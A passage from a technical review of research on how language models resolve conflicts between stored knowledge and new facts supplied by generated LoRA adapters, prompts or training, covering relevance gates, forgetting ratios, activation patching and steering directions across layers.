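On the counterintuitive questions, accuracy with the gate was 65%, 5 points above the model without an adapter. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the adapter's effect on the occasional question that passed the gate. But only 0.8 of the 20 questions passed on average, which could have raised accuracy by at most 4 points. At least 1 point of the gain must have another source, such as a difference between the runs.

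The gate judges relevance by matching words, which is a crude test. For example, it wrongly blocks the adapter for "What did WHO ban?" because the question shares no suitable word with a document about a ban by the World Health Organization. The gate let through 17 of 20 questions with such abbreviations or synonyms. With a small dictionary of acronyms and a minimum word length of three letters, it let through all 20, and override accuracy rose from 80% to 95%.

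The opposite mistake, leaving the adapter on when it should be off, may matter more. "What is the capital of Germany?" shares the word "capital" with the Lyon document, so the boosted adapter would probably stay on. The published tests of the gate use questions on unrelated subjects, so they don't measure how often the adapter damages answers about related facts.

They also compared the word-matching gate with one that switched the adapter on at random half the time, using 20 conflicts and 20 unrelated questions. The random gate cut override accuracy from 70% to 40%, but the model answered 90% of the unrelated questions correctly, compared with 85% for the word-matching gate. The unrelated questions were evidently too easy to show any harm from leaving the adapter on.

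With several documents, accuracy also depends on when the right adapter is selected. Doc-to-LoRA combines documents by adding their adapters, including those for irrelevant documents. Derehag applied all the adapters to layers 0–7, but only the adapter with the answer from layer 8 onwards. With eight documents, Gemma's F1 was 61.1, close to the 63.3 it scored with no adapters in the early layers. With 16 documents, the score fell to 11.1, so even perfect selection at layer 8 was too late to undo the interference. A gate based on words can avoid this because it selects an adapter before the model processes the question, but it would have to pick the right document from many similar ones.

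### Forgetting after further training

Norms can also guide the choice of layers to train, but this can hurt performance too. Abbes and colleagues found that the layers with the largest updates are often not the ones a pretrained transformer needs most. They also tested how well models retain one task after learning another. They measured the update to each layer on task A, then trained adapters in only the six layers with the largest updates, first on task A and then on task B. They repeated this with the six layers with the smallest updates. The forgetting ratio is the model's perplexity on task A after learning task B, divided by its perplexity on task A just before learning task B.

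| Model | Forgetting ratio, largest updates | Forgetting ratio, smallest updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| Transformers, average | 3.24 | 2.33 |
| State-space models, average | 2.11 | 2.00 |

Training the layers with the largest updates increased forgetting in all five transformers, although the smallest model accounts for much of the average difference. Abbes and colleagues suggest that training on both tasks changes the same narrow group of late layers, so the second task partly overwrites the first. For state-space models, the difference between the averages was not statistically significant, and individual models varied in both directions. In Mamba-370m the ratio was 2.93 for the largest updates and 1.48 for the smallest, while in Mamba-2.8B it was 2.68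 and 3.45.

A higher ratio doesn't always leave the model worse at task A. The transformers learned task A better in the layers with the largest updates, reaching an average perplexity of 1.71 compared with 2.00, so they had more to forget. Abbes and colleagues argue that this difference is too small to explain the extra forgetting. But in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with the largest updates had higher ratios and still ended up no worse. Multiplying each model's average starting perplexity by its average ratio gives a rough final perplexity for Qwen3-4B of 4.0 with the largest updates and 4.4 with the smallest, and for Llama-3.1-8B of 5.1 and 5.3.

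The experiment measures how much the model forgets a recently learned task, not prior knowledge. Doc-to-LoRA gives each document its own adapter, so the adapters can't overwrite one another in this way.

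## Where other kinds of intervention place the override

Adapter ablation shows which weight changes an override depends on. Most other research on rival answers uses activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The rival answer in these studies may come from the prompt, training or a generated adapter.

### How activation patching works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To find where a model works out the answer "Rome", an experimenter first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of every feed-forward block. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces one block's output with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every block shows which ones carry information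 about the landmark.

The pair of prompts determines what the test can find. Both of these are English sentences about a location, so the patch leaves that information in place and changes only the landmark. Zeroing the block would remove that information along with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language.

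To study an adapter with patching, an experimenter can ask "What is the capital of France?" in two runs and turn the adapter on in only one. Copying a state from the adapted run into the base run tests whether that state is enough to produce the answer "Lyon". Copying the matching state from the base run into the adapted run tests whether the override needs the adapted state. A patch can also target a single token, whereas setting B to zero in layer 12 removes that layer's change at every position. Patching could therefore show whether the information about Lyon is at the word "France" or has already reached the end of the question.

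However, patching locates information, not the weight change that produced it. Suppose the adapter's change to layer 8 introduces "Lyon" and layers 9 to 20 only pass it on. Copying the residual stream after layer 20 into the base run would produce "Lyon" even if the adapter had not changed those later layers. Copying the final vector always reproduces the adapted model's next token, so the earliest layer at which copying works is the informative result.

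Patching can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods produce such states. Some are harmless, but others can make the model behave in ways that reveal little about its normal operation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could also change the conclusions.

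### When the contradiction is in the prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a false sentence, such as "London is the capital of France", and told it either to ignore the sentence or to use nothing else. They fine-tuned the model to follow both instructions. The model got a question right only if it gave both expected answers, in this case Paris when told to ignore the sentence and London when told to rely on it.

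The researchers then patched the outputs of attention blocks at the last token, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12–16 of the model's 32 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When they switched it to London, London's probability in the intermediate layers stayed low until after layer 24. Layers 12–16 therefore seem to determine which source the model follows, while later layers seem to retrieve the answer. The researchers also kept the instruction the same and changed the answer, for example from Paris to Rome. They could not transfer either kind of answer effectively without patching layer 24.

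They also looked for a single direction in the residual stream that represents the choice of source. With u for a direction of length 1, h for the vector after layer 16 in the current run and h_s for the same vector in the run with the opposite instruction, the patched vector is

h̃ = h − u(uᵀh) + u(uᵀh_s)

This replaces one coordinate and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers trained u so that the replacement would switch the answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand, to 6 for an answer based on the false sentence or −6 for one based on prior knowledge. The model answered correctly for both sources on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the instruction was in the prompt. The same direction reached 73% in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had not been fine-tuned for this task.

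The exact layers are less certain than the general depth. Minder and colleagues first published slightly different layers for some of these tests, which they had found by hand instead of with their search algorithm. They also patched only attention outputs, while Doc-to-LoRA changes only feed-forward blocks. In addition, a direction that controls the answer might not be one the model normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over this problem, in which one group showed that patching a small set of directions can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and another questioned how often that happens.

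Later work found similar controls elsewhere. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction from the difference between a model's average state on a question alone and on the same question after a contradicting passage. They added or subtracted it at the layer where the two states were least alike. On a set of altered encyclopedia questions, this raised Gemma-2-9B's rate of answering from prior knowledge from 32.8% to 80.9%, compared with 58.6% for the method of Minder and colleagues. Steering towards the passage had a smaller effect, raising the rate of answers based on the passage from 52.6% to 65.4%. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) trained a direction for conflicts between an image and prior knowledge. Averaged over six models, this direction raised accuracy on both sources from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%.

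One direction probably does not cover every conflict. Lou and colleagues found that theirs also helped models use retrieved documents, conversation histories and written rules. But *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a direction taken from conflicts presented as an agent's memories had the wrong effect when the same kind of information was presented as ordinary context. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tried Minder and colleagues' direction on tasks such as counting letters, where Llama 3 tends to give common answers like multiples of ten, and found no significant improvement. Those prompts contain no passage with a rival answer, so a switch between passage and prior would have no alternative answer to select.

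Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, point out a more basic limit of using a single coordinate. It can show which source is ahead, but not how much each contributes when they agree or complement each other. They use two perpendicular directions instead, one per source. The limit matters less for the Lyon question, where the sources disagree, than for questions that combine a new fact with an old one.

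A generated adapter also leaves out attention to a passage in the prompt, a step that seems important in prompt conflicts. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) steered several models, including Gemma-2-2B, from recalling an answer to copying one from the prompt. The models attended to the passage again, and their feed-forward layers then promoted the answer found there. When the Lyon sentence is stored in an adapter, the prompt contains no such passage.

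### When both answers come from training

A model can also learn two contradictory facts during training, which is closer to the adapter case because both answers are in the weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four models on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of them, the training data included two versions that named different universities or employers. They also trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting versions.

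They then patched attention outputs at the last token of a prompt, such as one asking where the person studied. The replacement outputs came either from a prompt about another person with the desired answer (ordinary patching) or from the second copy of the model on the same prompt (cross-model patching). The researchers counted how often patching a single layer switched the answer, and repeated the cross-model test on contradictions about real subjects. The table gives the success rate at the best layer, with that layer's number in brackets.

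| Model | Layers | Invented people, ordinary patching | Invented people, cross-model | Real subjects, cross-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 23.5% (43) | 21.4% (44) | 14.1% (46) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 72.6% (14) | 61.9% (14) | 42.5% (14) |
| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 64.9% (28) | 66.5% (28) | 30.3% (28) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 62.6% (33) | 58.6% (35) | 27.4% (33) |

The best layer was near the end of the network in every case. In GPT-2 XL, certainty about the answer rose at about the same rate in the models with and without contradictions until layer 40, then fell in the model with contradictions. Pham and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the last few layers.

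The late peak is partly a result of where the researchers looked. An initial analysis had shown larger contributions from attention in the later layers, so they concentrated on those and left the feed-forward blocks largely unexamined. That analysis used the logit lens, which they acknowledge is less reliable in early layers, so early layers may contribute to the conflict without showing up in these tests.

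The lower success on real subjects is also hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues suggest that facts from a model's original training are more entangled. But they required the whole name to match for real subjects, and checked only the first token of answers about invented people. The stricter rule could account for some of the gap.

Patching 30 selected attention heads worked better than patching one layer. With ordinary patching on invented people, success rose to between 77.2% and 98.6%. On real subjects, cross-model patching of the selected heads changed 35.4% to 61.1% of answers. Hardly any individual head mattered across most people, and patching only the most widely shared heads had much less effect. The researchers therefore think that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the stronger circuit determines the answer. This resembles the contest between the prior and adapter margins,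 although they didn't measure those margins.

Cross-model patching would be easy to apply to the Lyon question without further training, because Gemma-2B with and without its adapter can serve as the two models required.

### When the rival answer comes from an adapter or a prompt

In the three-way conflicts that Zheng and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B followed the prompt in 57.1% of cases, about twice as often as it followed the SHINE adapter. To check whether the prompt's false answers were simply more believable, the researchers swapped them with the adapter's. The model still followed the prompt almost twice as often as the adapter. In 70.7% of the examples where it had first followed the prompt, it did so again after the swap, even though this meant giving the other false answer.

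They also examined how the adapter changes the model's internal state. For each question, they subtracted the state without the adapter, h_clean, from the state with it, and divided the difference into two parts:

Δh = Δh_parallel + Δh_orthogonal

The parallel part lies along h_clean, so it only lengthens, shortens or, if large enough, reverses the existing vector. The orthogonal part points in a new direction. If h_clean is (10, 0) and the adapter changes it to (11, 4), the parallel part is (1, 0) and the orthogonal part is (0, 4).

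The researchers added each part separately to the clean run, one layer at a time. At the last token, the orthogonal part made the adapter's answer much more likely, especially from the middle-to-late layers onwards. The parallel part had far less effect at nearly every layer. Neither part had much effect at the last token of the question's subject, where earlier work had located factual recall.

They conclude that the adapter moves the state in a new direction instead of strengthening what is already there. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' claim that overrides fail because the push is too small, since a push in a new direction can also be too small.

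The weak effect of the parallel part is also unsurprising, because the rescaling before each layer turns (11, 0) and (10, 0) into the same input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any change is also mostly orthogonal to a given vector. A better test of the magnitude claim would check whether the shifts on failed overrides also point towards the document's answer but are shorter than the shifts on successful overrides.

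Zheng and colleagues found that the size of a shift matters. They averaged the orthogonal shifts caused by adapters over 1,000 examples, then added multiples of that average to the model's state on 100 new examples. Larger multiples made the adapter's answer more likely and the prompt's answer less likely. The average covers many unrelated facts, so it can hardly contain the answer to any particular question. It probably carries a general signal to follow the adapter. Boosting may work partly by strengthening such a signal and partly by making Lyon itself more prominent.

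Their tests of reasoning are stronger evidence that magnitude is not the only problem. Some questions needed two facts, such as a person's employer and the city where that employer is based. When one fact came from the base model and the other from the prompt, Qwen3-8B reached the final answer in 80.1% or 83.0% of cases, depending on the order. When the adapter supplied the other fact in place of the prompt, the rates were 3.1% and 0.25%.

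In another version, the adapter contained two facts of the same type about different subjects. The model usually stopped at the intermediate answer, and it gave the wrong subject's answer almost as often as the right subject's (46.1% and 47.6% for one set of questions). The adapter seemed to respond to the type of fact without reliably telling the subjects apart. Multiplying its weights would strengthen both answers. If Doc-to-LoRA has the same weakness, a boosted Lyon adapter might also make the model name Lyon as the capital of Germany.

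### Telling the model to trust the document

Cheng and colleagues compared their adapters with several ways of putting the document in the prompt. The Gemma results cover the 130 medium and deep conflicts in KID-Bench, and the Mistral results cover 60 conflicts.

| Method | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 63.8% | 98.3% |
| Document and an instruction to trust it | 99.2% | 100% |
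| Find the relevant sentence, then answer | 84.6% | 55% |
| Find the relevant sentence, then search again with it | 50.0% | 95% |
| Boosted adapter, no document | 76.9% | – |

The boosted adapter beats the plain prompt on Gemma, but the instruction to trust the document beats both by a wide margin. With that instruction, Gemma gave the document's answer on 129 of the 130 questions, 46 more than with the plain prompt. The instruction adds no information about Lyon, so Gemma could evidently read the new fact but often did not use it. This fits the distinction Minder and colleagues draw between choosing a source and retrieving its answer.

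Cheng and colleagues object that a user has to know about the conflict to write such an instruction, and must repeat it in every prompt. Adapters avoid both problems, which is a practical advantage, but this doesn't affect what the comparison shows about the model. A useful test would give the adapted model a similar instruction, such as to assume that well-known facts may have changed. If this produced many more overrides, the choice of source would be limiting the adapter as well.

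Mistral nearly always gives the answer stated in a document in its prompt, yet its unboosted adapter succeeded on only 55.8% of all KID-Bench conflicts. Something is therefore lost when the hypernetwork turns the document into weights, since these failures can't come mainly from Doc-to-LoRA imitating a model that doesn't follow documents. In Gemma, both problems may contribute.

### Which depths can be compared

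The next table converts the layers into positions from 0% (the input) to 100% (the output).

| Source of the rival answer | Study | What the experimenter changed | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Minder and colleagues | Attention outputs, last token | 38–53% for choosing the source, 75–78% for retrieving the answer |
| Training | Pham and colleagues | Attention outputs, last token | 88–100% |
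| Adapter | Zheng and colleagues | Residual stream, last token | Rising in the middle-to-late layers |
| Adapter (Gemma-2B) | Cheng and colleagues | Feed-forward weight changes, all tokens | 69–100% |

In all four settings, changes in the second half of the network strongly affect which answer the model gives. This makes it less likely that Gemma's dependence on its late adapter changes is specific to KID-Bench. But the agreement is only broad, and the Mistral ablation doesn't clearly fit it, since the largest loss came from layers at 28–56% depth.

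The exact positions can't be compared, because layers 12–16 in Minder and colleagues' study process an explicit instruction about which source to use, and neither the biographies nor KID-Bench's ordinary questions contain one. The two attention studies also can't show whether feed-forward changes at the same depth would matter. Patching doesn't locate weight changes, so an early change could have started the override even if the peak is late.

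### Finding a behaviour and changing it

Even a correct location may be a poor place to intervene. Causal tracing is a form of patching that restores original activations in a run with a corrupted prompt. Researchers had used it to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact, but in 2023 Hase and colleagues found that its results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit.

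Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, also found that MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about chest X-rays, sometimes changed its answer when they reworded a question. They found a feature in layer 17 that responded to the wording. In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" gave a margin of 8.75 in favor of "yes", while "Is pleural fluid present?" gave −0.625. Removing the feature's change between the two wordings raised the second margin to 2.0, which restored the original answer and recovered 28% of the difference. Ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average.

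They therefore trained a LoRA adapter in layers 15–19 to make the answers consistent, then compared it with two adapters elsewhere. All three eliminated the changed answers on 355 validation examples, but they reduced the margin difference by different amounts.

| Layers trained | Average difference between margins | Reduction | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – | 0 |
| 0–10 | 0.26 | 86% | 4.8 million |
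| 15–19 | 0.38 | 80% | 4.4 million |
| 25–33 | 0.70 | 63% | 7.9 million |

The adapter on the early layers did best, although the feature was in layer 17. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that an early change prevents sensitivity to wording from developing, so later layers have nothing to correct. The early adapter's advantage over the one on layers 15–19 is small, and it covered 11 layers instead of five. With as many parameters per layer as the other two adapters, it would have about 9.6 million, roughly twice the published count, so either it was smaller per layer or the count is wrong. Only one patched example supports the claim that the layer 17 feature causes answers to change.

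Cheng and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch for overrides. They tested ROME, an editing method from 2022, on Mistral-7B, using gradient descent to change only the down-projection in layer 5. ROME produced the new answer on 29 of 40 questions, close to the boosted adapter's 31. Layer 5 is in the early group, and removing that group in the ablation reduced Mistral's overrides the least. The comparison is loose because the ablation used different questions and ROME optimizes each edit for the desired answer. But it shows that editing a layer outside the group a generated adapter seems to need most can still override prior knowledge.
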